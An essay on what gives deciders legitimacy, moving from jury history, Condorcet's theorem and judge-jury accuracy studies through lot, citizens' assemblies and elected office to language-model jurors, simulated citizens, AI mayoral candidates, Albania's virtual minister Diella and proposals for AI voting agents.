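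Judges could still pressure jurors. In 1670 a London court tried the Quakers William Penn and William Mead over a street meeting where Penn had preached. The jury at first found Penn guilty only of speaking in Gracechurch Street, which was not a crime. The court locked the jurors up for two nights without food, drink or heat, and fined them when they acquitted both men. One juror, Edward Bushel, refused to pay and went to prison.

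Chief Justice John Vaughan freed him and ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. He reasoned that a judge could not know a jury was wrong, because jurors might have local knowledge that nobody had mentioned in court, and two honest people can draw different conclusions from the same testimony. Juries would also be pointless if they had to follow the judge's view. Courts now exclude jurors who know about the case, so Vaughan's point about local knowledge no longer applies, but judges still cannot punish jurors for their verdict.

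A jury can acquit someone who has plainly broken the law. In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, even though the judge had told jurors that his main defence had no basis in law. People who value juries for their accuracy should count this as a mistake, but those who value them as a check on the state may think juries exist to reach such verdicts.

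### The competence defence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their votes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

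where k is the number of people who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

If 11 jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 of them are right. The group does much better than any of its members but worse than a single decider who is right 90 per cent of the time. It would take 41 jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time to outperform her. If each juror were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 would be right only about 25 per cent of the time.

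Real jurors don't vote independently, because they hear the same witnesses and then spend hours persuading one another. If twelve people who were each right 60 per cent of the time voted independently, they would agree on the right verdict about once in 460 trials, and almost every jury that needed unanimity would fail to reach a verdict. In practice most juries reach one. Discussion may well improve their verdicts, but Condorcet's theorem cannot show this because it assumes independent votes.

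The best evidence on real juries comes from comparing them with judges. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago surveyed judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials about how they would have decided without a jury. Colleagues on the same research project had secretly recorded a few juries in Kansas with the judges' permission, but after a hostile Senate hearing Congress made this a crime. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, partly repeated the survey with more than 300 trials from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. The statistician Bruce Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, compared the two sets of results, leaving out juries that failed to agree:

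| | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquitted, judge would have convicted | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicted, judge would have acquitted | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in 80 per cent of the earlier cases and 77 per cent of the later ones. But both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62 per cent of the time even if each decided at random at its usual conviction rate. In personal injury cases, Kalven and Zeisel found 79 per cent agreement, according to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, and the juries were no more inclined than the judges to favour the person suing.

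Spencer used the rate of agreement between judge and jury to estimate their accuracy. Suppose each is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 80 per cent implies that p is about 89 per cent, and a rate of 77 per cent implies about 87 per cent. These estimates are probably too high, because a lying witness can fool both judge and jury, and their shared mistake then raises the estimate.

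With further assumptions, Spencer estimated that juries in the later study convicted 25 per cent of the innocent defendants and acquitted 14 per cent of the guilty ones, and that about one conviction in ten was wrong. The margins of error are wide, and he warned against applying the results to other courts because the cases were not a random sample. Judges seemed slightly more accurate overall, but juries were less likely to convict an innocent person. Anyone who thinks wrongful convictions are much worse than wrongful acquittals could therefore prefer the jury on competence alone.

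When judge and jury disagree, the jury is usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence "liberated" jurors to act on their own values. Farrell and Givelber (2010) revisited this idea in *Liberation Reconsidered*. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements. Judges mostly seemed to need less proof to convict, although they acquitted more often than juries when they thought the prosecution's case was weak. The US Supreme Court has treated the difference as a reason for having juries, holding in a passage quoted in *Liberation Reconsidered* that a defendant may avoid "the more tutored but perhaps less sympathetic reaction of the single judge".

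Verdict accuracy below 90 per cent leaves plenty of room for a machine to do better, but the improvement would be hard to prove because in most trials nobody learns the truth. A machine that agreed with judges 95 per cent of the time might only have learned to repeat their mistakes.

### Language models as jurors

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) a mock trial that other researchers had already run with people. The transcript describes a sexual assault case. Its 24 versions vary the defendant's race, his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and how long the accuser waited to report him (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged every version 32 times.

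On average, the models estimated the probability of guilt at about 64 per cent, slightly above the human average of 59. But they voted to convict in only 21 per cent of their responses, against 49 per cent for people, apparently because they applied a higher standard of proof. Their estimates also varied much less, with standard deviations of 3 to 12 points depending on the model, compared with 22 to 32 among people.

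The models shared some of the human jurors' biases. They were harsher on White defendants, as the people had been, and far harsher on a defendant with five accusers. They were also harsher when the accuser had reported sooner, which had made little difference to people. Giving weight to five accusers may not be a bias, though courts often restrict evidence of other allegations for fear that jurors will make too much of it. Because the case is fictional, the experiment can show how closely the models resemble human jurors but not whether they are more accurate.

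Consistency is good for defendants, because two people with identical cases should get the same verdict. But it undermines the idea of a machine jury, because twelve copies of one model are much closer to one juror than to twelve. Adding copies therefore brings little of the improvement expected under Condorcet's theorem.

A panel could instead use different models, or give one model different personalities. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had twenty newer models play jurors with invented backgrounds and political views in 500 deliberately controversial criminal cases. The jurors often disagreed. On average, the most common verdict in a case won about 65 per cent of the votes, and only three cases were unanimous. Jurors were generally harsher on defendants from backgrounds opposite to their own, and their assigned politics strongly affected how serious a crime they found.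 In fifteen of the twenty models, an emotional statement from the defendant made verdicts slightly harsher on average.

Whoever chose the models and wrote the personalities would therefore have considerable influence over the verdict. Lawyers compete for that influence when they select a human jury, but the random summons limits how much they can have.

Wu notes that some lawyers already rehearse their cases in front of simulated juries. They have reason to be careful, because when Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on mock trials involving partly redacted confessions, the models made systematic errors in predicting how real jurors would interpret the confessions.

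Courts are more likely to let human jurors hear a machine's opinion than to replace the jurors. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments on such advice in Japan, where citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together. Participants read about a murder committed by either a sympathetic killer, such as a woman whose husband had beaten her for years, or an unsympathetic one. A judge and an AI always gave opposite recommendations, and participants chose between prison and a suspended sentence on an eight-point scale.

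The researchers expected people to side with the judge when the killer was sympathetic, but they found no preference for the judge or the AI in either experiment. People's answers depended on the killer's story. In the first experiment, where higher numbers meant prison, the average answer was 3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 for a wife who was simply fed up with her sick husband.

This does not show that jurors resist advice, because participants may have given the two recommendations equal weight, so that they cancelled out. Participants may also have ignored both. The results cannot distinguish these explanations because the experiments had no group without advice and no group that heard only from the AI. More than half of the participants failed questions checking whether they had read the story, leaving 787 people in the first analysis and 860 in the second.

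If a court gave jurors a machine's recommendation, the rules that protect juries would make it very hard to find out how they used it. The jurors could adopt it in ten minutes without discussing the evidence, and their verdict would be as valid as any other. They would give no reasons, and the law would forbid or discourage them from describing their deliberations. A judge who signs a machine's draft at least leaves a written decision that others can compare with it.

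### Deciders who could be defendants

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, looked for a defence of human judgment that would survive better machines. They expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to wear thin. In its place, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, propose role-reversibility. Their argument runs roughly like this:

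1. In a democracy, citizens are not merely subject to judgment. They are jointly responsible for it, because they impose the law on themselves.
2. This is true of a particular judgment only if the decider and the person judged could have changed places. A juror can then think that she might have been in the dock, and the defendant can think that he might have been on the jury.
3. A machine can produce verdicts, but it cannot go to prison or suffer any of the other things a verdict does to a person.
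4. So a machine's verdict is not an act of self-rule, however accurate it is.

"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment", by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, uses the jury as its main example of role-reversibility, the principle that people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves. They do not claim that this was the historical reason for juries, but they think it explains some of their central features and is among the best reasons to keep them. Jurors who could face the same punishment are likely to take the decision more seriously, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility has value even if it never makes a verdict more accurate. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article favourably for the online law journal Jotwell in 2019, quotes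 their view that jurors respond to the act of judging "as humans, not as officials".

Actual juries only partly meet the condition that jurors and defendants could change places. Foreigners can be tried by juries on which they cannot serve. Many American states bar people with felony convictions from jury service, some of them for life, so a former defendant may never be able to serve. A wealthy retired juror is also unlikely to be tried for street robbery. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that these are reasons to open juries to more people, and that jurors can at least formally change places with defendants, while a machine cannot.

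A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The models that Sun and colleagues tested were more lenient than people, and a programmer could easily make a system more lenient still. If mercy only means punishing less than the rules allow, a machine can be merciful. The claim is more plausible if mercy means that someone who knows what punishment is like, and could have faced it herself, decides to hold back. But then the claim adds little to the original argument, because it assumes that the decider must be someone who could be punished.

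Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. A democracy needs it to reach those ends when judges are human, but may be able to reach them in other ways when judges are machines. For instance, people who are exempt from a law may apply it carelessly or cruelly, and being subject to it gives them a reason not to. Exemption does not affect a machine in this way, and engineers might be able to make it careful by other means. More generally, he argues that new technology can separate ideals that used to go together, so people should examine each one afresh.

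Brennan-Marquez and Henderson disagree with Ebrahimi Afrouzi about whether role-reversibility matters for its own sake. A human judge with lifelong immunity from prosecution could still be as careful and humane as any other judge. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right if her judgments would still lack something, while Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right if immunity is bad only because it usually makes judges worse.

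In a somewhat similar real case, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London still hears final appeals from several Caribbean countries, although its judges mostly live under British law. Many people in those countries want to end the arrangement, often because they think an independent people should have its own judges, not because they think the London judges decide badly. Their objection gives some support to the idea of judgment as self-rule, but it concerns who belongs to a political community more than who could go to prison.

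In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes AI judges because, he argues, they cannot give the kind of rationale that a valid legal decision needs. That objection would also be a problem for juries, which give no rationale.

### Lot and election in Athens

Ancient Athens used the lot far more widely than any modern state. In the fourth century BC it filled its courts using an allotment machine called the *kleroterion*, a stone slab with columns of slots. Each man who wanted to serve that day handed in a ticket with his name on it, and an official put the tickets into the slots. Someone then poured black and white balls into a tube on the side of the slab and released them one at a time. Each ball decided whether the men in one row of tickets served (white) or went home (black). A further draw assigned those chosen to particular courts, so litigants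 could not know beforehand which jurors to bribe.

The Athenians also used lot to fill most public offices and the Council of 500, which prepared business for the citizens' assembly. Terms were short, and a man could sit on the council only twice in his life, so a large share of citizens held power at some point. Aristotle thought it democratic to choose officials by lot and oligarchic to elect them, since elections favour the well known and the well born. He also described democratic freedom as ruling and being ruled in turn, which is close to role-reversibility.

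The Athenians elected their ten generals each year instead of choosing them by lot. Generals could stand again without limit, and Pericles won fifteen years in a row. Later the Athenians also elected some of the officials in charge of money. According to Xenophon, Socrates's accuser complained that he taught people to despise the constitution for choosing officials by lot, when nobody would choose a pilot, a carpenter or a flute-player that way. The Athenians seem to have applied similar reasoning to generals. A bad general could lose the fleet in an afternoon, and ordinary citizens could judge a general's record even if they couldn't command an army.

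Under this division of labour, a highly capable machine would be a candidate for general rather than juror. The generals remained answerable to ordinary citizens, who did not always judge them well. In 406 BC the assembly condemned eight generals together for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors after a naval victory. It executed the six who had come home, and soon regretted it.

### Choosing a modern assembly

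Since the 1980s, and much more often since about 2010, governments have brought together randomly chosen citizens to discuss a public question and recommend what to do. A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members. They hear experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups and then vote.

These assemblies rely on what Revel and Pénigaud call the microcosm hypothesis, that a small representative sample can stand for the whole population. Ordinary opinion polls rely on it too, but they collect opinions people may never have thought about. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. As Revel and Pénigaud point out, the result is a hypothetical opinion, and most of the public may not hold it.

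A fair draw is hard to arrange because citizens' assemblies usually cannot force people to attend. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen households, and often only a few per cent volunteer. Volunteers tend to be more educated and more interested in politics than other people. To correct for this, organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, and look for a panel of volunteers that meets them all.

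Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of 10, and 80 of them are graduates. If half of the panel must be non-graduates, each non-graduate has a 25 per cent chance of a place (5 in 20), while each graduate has about a 6 per cent chance (5 in 80). Organisers using one quota can still give everyone within a group the same chance, but when six or seven quotas overlap, a simple method that fills the panel one person at a time can leave some volunteers with almost no chance.

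*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Bailey Flanigan and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that deals with this. In outline, a computer searches for many different panels that each satisfy every quota. It then gives each panel a probability so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a place has as high a chance as possible, then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on. Finally, the organisers draw one panel by lot, which they can do in public with numbered balls.

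The method makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow, but only among people who volunteered. Athenians who wanted to serve also had to present themselves, whereas jurors have no choice. People value the lot both for giving an equal chance of power and for producing a panel that resembles the public. These aims therefore conflict in a modern assembly, and organisers usually give priority to resemblance.

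### Lawmaking by lot and the objection from deference

Some philosophers want to give such panels real power. Alexander Guerrero argues in *Against Elections* (2014) that elections no longer make politicians answerable to the public, because voters know too little about most issues and powerful interests can pay for campaigns and influence whoever wins. He would replace elected legislatures with many legislatures that each handle a single issue, such as agriculture or health. Each would have 300 members, drawn by lot for three years, who would learn from experts and then make law. He argues that powerful interests would find it harder to influence members who never need votes or donations.

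Guerrero defends choosing deciders by lot mainly for its results, so his argument gives little reason to prefer a lottery to an AI that decides better. An AI that nobody could bribe or lobby would meet his objection to elections, though its builders would be an obvious target for the interests that now seek to influence politicians.

Hélène Landemore, in *Open Democracy* (2020), values the lot more for its own sake. She argues that elections close off power to people who are not ambitious, confident or well connected, while a random draw gives everyone the same chance to represent others. Her earlier work argues that a varied group often solves problems better than a group of similar experts, because its members make different mistakes. A machine might solve problems better than the varied group, but it could not give anyone an equal chance to govern.

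Cristina Lafont, the strongest critic of this kind of lawmaking, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that it would require citizens to defer blindly. Members of an assembly change their minds as they learn, which is the purpose of holding one, so by the end they no longer think like the public they were drawn from. If their decision is binding, everyone else has to obey people they did not choose and cannot vote out, without having heard the evidence and discussion that led to the decision.

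A supporter of assemblies might say that the members are like other citizens, so a citizen who wasn't chosen would probably have reached the same conclusion. Lafont answers that assemblies rarely agree unanimously, so that citizen cannot know whether she would have been in the majority or the minority.

Irish experience partly supports Lafont. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended a more liberal abortion law, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In March 2024, however, large majorities rejected two amendments on family and care that originated in another assembly, though the government had changed the proposed wording. In both cases the public had the final say. Lafont does not object to assemblies that advise voters, challenge a government or draw attention to a neglected issue.

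The same objection seems weaker against juries. They also bind a defendant and the public without giving reasons, but they apply a law made by others to one person after a public trial, whereas an assembly with legislative power would make rules for everyone.

Much of Lafont's objection also applies to a lawmaking AI. Citizens would not have gone through its reasoning, and they would have even less reason to think it started out like them. An AI could, however, explain its proposal to every citizen individually and answer every objection for as long as the citizen liked. An assembly's members could not do this for several million people, and the assembly disbands when its work is over. The AI's explanations would make deference less blind, provided they gave its real reasons and not simply whatever persuaded each listener. But citizens would have control only if they could vote on the result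 or remove the system, and the AI would then have much the same role as the Irish assemblies.

### Simulated citizens

AI can also assist an assembly without replacing its members. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statements predicted to rank highest, the members criticise the winner, and the model revises it. In 56 per cent of cases, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, who were other participants rather than professionals. Views within the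 groups also moved closer together.

People still make the final choice here, but only among statements that the machine has written and sorted, so nobody can vote for a compromise it never drafts. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions for similar reasons. They think some parts of the process are valuable in themselves, and that where people disagree deeply, only a fair and transparent procedure can settle the matter. They are more hopeful about using models to help citizens inform themselves and hold leaders to account.

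Other projects replace the participants with AI models. Lazar and Manuali describe one that trained language models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for people in collective decisions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built a model of each person. The models predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Revel and Pénigaud note that researchers have also proposed using simulated citizens' assemblies to decide what values powerful AI systems should have.

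Such a panel seems to solve several problems. Nobody has to give up their weekends, so the sample need not be limited to volunteers. It might even answer Lafont's objection, because a citizen could check what her own model concluded after being given all the evidence, instead of guessing whether she would have sided with the majority.

How well a simulated assembly would work depends on whether deliberation changes models' answers as it changes people's. A model may accurately predict someone's survey answers but not what she would think after three weekends of argument with strangers. The very low variation that Sun and colleagues found suggests that models could understate how much people differ. Researchers could test this by running real and simulated assemblies side by side, and the simulations might be very good.

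Even then, the panel would lack most of what gives selection by lot its authority. A draw gives every citizen the same chance of holding power, but a person whose model is on the panel holds no power and may not know that the panel is meeting. Her model is not subject to the law it votes for, so the panel is not role-reversible, although the people it imitates are. A perfect simulation would also remove the reason to draw lots, because the organisers could simulate the whole population and count the results, which would amount to a very large opinion poll.

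Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews one selected voter each year and works out from the answers who should govern. As with Rawls's bets, correctly predicting what the country wants is not enough to give the result authority. A simulated jury also could not have done what Bushel and his fellow jurors did, which was to refuse to give way when they were at risk themselves. A prediction that some jurors would refuse would not have protected Penn.

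A simulated panel could also gain authority if each citizen appointed her model as her proxy, checked how it was going to vote and overruled it when she disagreed. The model's authority would then come from her authorisation, much as a representative's does, rather than from selection by lot. That authority would be doubtful if she never checked.

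## Elected office

Unlike a lottery, an election lets voters look for the best candidate, and they do find some ability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians scored higher on average than the people they represented on the army's conscription tests of intelligence and leadership. But a winner's authority doesn't depend on ability. In 2017, two candidates for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates tied with 11,608 votes each. An official drew the Republican's name from a bowl, and the Republican took the seat with the same powers as delegates who had won by large margins.

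### What the winner gets

The winner of an election gets permission to decide on other people's behalf for a fixed term, but voters can't dictate the decisions. The French constitution makes any binding instruction to a member of parliament void, and Germany's frees members from all orders. The winner keeps this permission even after becoming unpopular. An American president who loses an election in November can still veto bills and pardon criminals until his successor takes over in January.

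An elected official's authority comes from a count in which every vote counts equally, so an economist's vote counts no more than her neighbour's, even on economic policy. Philosophers disagree about why this equality matters, and real systems achieve it only in part. For example, California and Wyoming each elect two senators, although California has nearly seventy times as many people.

Voters can also remove officials. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), thought this was the main point of democracy, since a people that can dismiss bad rulers without bloodshed has less need to find wise ones. Voters may blame politicians for events outside their control. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that Americans punish incumbents for droughts, and that beach towns in New Jersey punished Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks in 1916. Anthony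 Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the shark case and found little evidence that the attacks affected the vote. Even if voters sometimes misplace blame, the threat of dismissal gives politicians who want to stay in office a reason to govern carefully.

An election makes someone answerable for what happens. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. An official inquiry later concluded that the government was not to blame for the invasion, but Carrington had already answered for it because it happened while he held the office.

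A change in the law could give a machine most features of elected office. Citizens could elect it for five years by equal votes and switch it off early if they disliked the results. But dismissal would not threaten it as it threatens a politician unless its developers had made it want to stay in office. It would be strange to give that desire to a machine that people might need to remove. It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to resign.

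### Who may stand

Eligibility rules hardly test competence. A member of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25, have been a citizen for seven years and live in the state that elects her. In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) the Supreme Court held that the House could not exclude a duly elected member who met these conditions. A candidate for the British parliament must be an adult with a qualifying citizenship and must submit ten local voters' signatures and a £500 deposit.

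Some countries have also required a minimum level of education. Pakistan introduced a rule in 2002 that members of parliament must have a university degree, and its Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2008. A number of members turned out to have bought or forged their degrees. In 2015, India's Supreme Court upheld a law in the state of Haryana that requires candidates for village councils to have a minimum of schooling. Critics pointed out that the law excluded a large share of poor women.

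A machine with excellent policies would fail at a more basic stage, since it has no age, citizenship or home address.

### Handing decisions to experts

Elected politicians have delegated a great deal of power to bodies they expect to decide better. Statutes let agencies approve medicines, license nuclear plants and set limits on pollution. Independent central banks are the most striking example, because interest rates affect almost everyone and the people who set them are not elected.

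Under the Bank of England Act 1998, a committee of nine sets Britain's interest rate. The usual explanation is expertise, but economists have a different one, which Robert Barro and David Gordon set out in a short model in 1983. In a simple version, a government tries to minimise the loss

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is how much the government values the brief rise in employment that unexpected inflation brings. Once wages are fixed, the government does best by choosing π = b. People can see this coming, so they expect b from the start. Nobody is surprised, employment doesn't rise, and the loss is ½b². If b is 4, the country gets 4 per cent inflation and a loss of 8, where a believable promise of zero inflation would have given a loss of nothing.

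People believe a central banker's promise of low inflation more readily if she cares less about employment over the next few months, even if she is no better an economist than the finance minister. She needs protection from voters and from ministers who want a boom before an election, so the threat of dismissal that keeps a politician careful would make her worse at her job. A machine might be even better at keeping such a promise, if nobody could secretly change its settings.

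The elected government still sets the Bank of England's aim, currently 2 per cent inflation, and makes appointments, including the four outside members of the Monetary Policy Committee, whom the chancellor chooses. Parliament can repeal the statute that gives the Bank control of interest rates, and the Treasury can take back that control in an emergency, subject to Parliament's approval.

Parliament created the Bank's committee for its competence, but the committee's decisions are binding because of the statute, even when its results are poor. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, more than five times the target, and the governor had to write public letters explaining why. Politicians complained loudly, but every decision the committee took that year was binding, and Parliament left its powers unchanged.

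American law similarly distinguishes the body that decides from the people who supply the answer. The Federal Communications Commission makes telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. A private company forecasts how much money the fund needs, and its forecast takes effect if the commission does nothing for fourteen days. Opponents argued that the commission had given a private body the power to tax. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because the company only advises and the commission can reject its figures. On that reasoning, an agency could probably use a machine's forecasts in the same way, however rarely it changed them.

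### What legislatures refuse to hand over

In 2010 Congress tried to extend the central bank model to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, by creating the Independent Payment Advisory Board, with fifteen expert members. If forecasts showed spending growing too fast, the board would draw up cuts, which would take effect unless Congress replaced or blocked them.

The statute barred the board from rationing care, raising taxes or premiums, making patients pay a larger share, reducing benefits or changing who was eligible. The board could cut little besides the prices that Medicare pays to doctors, drug companies and insurers. Many members of both parties opposed even this. No president ever filled a seat on the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

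Congress had thus kept the power to decide who should lose out, and then decided that it wanted control of prices back as well. It has been similarly reluctant to delegate tax policy. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) that an independent body might design the tax system within goals set by Congress. Congress has shown no interest in the idea, even though tax law is at least as technical as monetary policy.

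The distinction isn't sharp, because a rise in interest rates also moves money from borrowers to savers. But politicians can present that as a side effect of controlling inflation, while a tax schedule shows who will pay. If legislatures treat AI as they have treated experts, they will first delegate decisions where everyone accepts the aim and the losers are hard to identify.

### Machines on the ballot

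A few candidates have asked voters directly to give AI a role in government. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda stood for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with a robot's face on his posters and a promise to let AI guide the city's budget. He came last of three with 4,013 votes, about 9 per cent. He stood again in 2022 and lost to the same incumbent.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promising to leave the decisions to VIC, a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could run, which ruled out software. The county clerk put Miller on the ballot under his own name, so the objection no longer applied. OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, and Miller won 327 votes in the August primary, about 3 per cent.

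In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Residents could talk to an AI version of him at any hour, and a panel of local volunteers would score the policies that came out of those conversations. He promised to vote in Parliament as the panel preferred. He finished last with 179 votes.

In each case, a human candidate met the eligibility rules, would have held the office, and promised to do what a machine or its users recommended. Because mayors and members of parliament decide for themselves once in office, no voter could have enforced the promise, and nobody could have stopped the winner from following the machine in everything. The low vote totals are weak evidence of whether the public would accept a capable AI in government, since these were novelty campaigns by unknown candidates, and two of them made an untested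 promise that relied on software from 2024 or earlier.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania went further, at least in its publicity. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The president's decree therefore left Diella out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The Albanian Government's official list has sixteen ministers besides Rama, and mentions Diella only as one of the prime minister's duties. The sixteen took their oath with a hand on the constitution. The opposition called even this arrangement unconstitutional,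 according to the Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*.

When Rama presented his programme to parliament, a video showed Diella's avatar asking lawmakers to judge it "not by my origin, but by my function". This appeal based legitimacy on competence, but Diella had no record in procurement to judge. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, Fortune (2025) reported. The vote gave authority to Rama's government but could not make Diella a minister, because the decree had not appointed it.

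The following year, Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued for €1 million. She says she had agreed only to a year as the website's assistant (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). The government rejects the claim. Prosecutors, meanwhile, were investigating the state agency that developed Diella, whose senior officials they accuse of rigging tenders and taking bribes. Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Even if bidders cannot bribe Diella, its trustworthiness still depends on the people who can alter it.

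By late 2026 Diella still had no power to decide anything. Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement on 17 November, but his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, mostly described plans. Work on the new electronic system was about to begin. Diella would gather each company's records from more than forty public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect documents, and would oversee the writing of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, people will still make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, at the signing of an agreement with the United Nations' procurement office, gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve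 të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that Rama now has a second assistant, called Gjoni.

If the plan goes ahead, Diella will prepare decisions and officials will ratify them. That could well reduce corruption, but it could also make it even less clear who is responsible. An observer quoted by the Lowy Institute joked that politicians will blame the bot for unpopular decisions. The decree puts Rama in charge of Diella, but the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that existing laws do not define who is accountable for an AI system's actions.

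### An agent for every voter

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) makes the more radical proposal that every citizen have an AI agent that knows her opinions and votes for her on every bill. She could decide how much freedom to give it and step in whenever she liked. Direct democracy has never worked in large countries because nobody has time to read all the legislation, but the agents could read it.

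Lavi considers three dangers that would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. The public might vote capriciously or be manipulated, so a constitution would have to put some matters beyond an ordinary vote. Only politicians could introduce the system, and they would have to give up their own power to do it, which Lavi finds the most serious difficulty. The third danger is the loss of privacy, to which Lavi replies that people already share their politics online and would have less to fear from a state in which power was so widely spread. But secret ballots also protect voters from employers, relatives and anyone offering money. A vote buyer today cannot check how someone voted, but could do so if the voter were able to show him her agent's settings.

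The proposal depends on how well a machine can predict what someone wants. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. He and his colleagues trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then had the models predict each remaining volunteer's choices from only a short description, with details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

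The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the bundle rule doesn't apply, with 65 to 77 per cent accuracy. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones given a long interview with each voter would probably do much better.

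Predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers scored each proposal by the share of its pairings it won. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in these scores across the full group. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to roughly 75 per cent.

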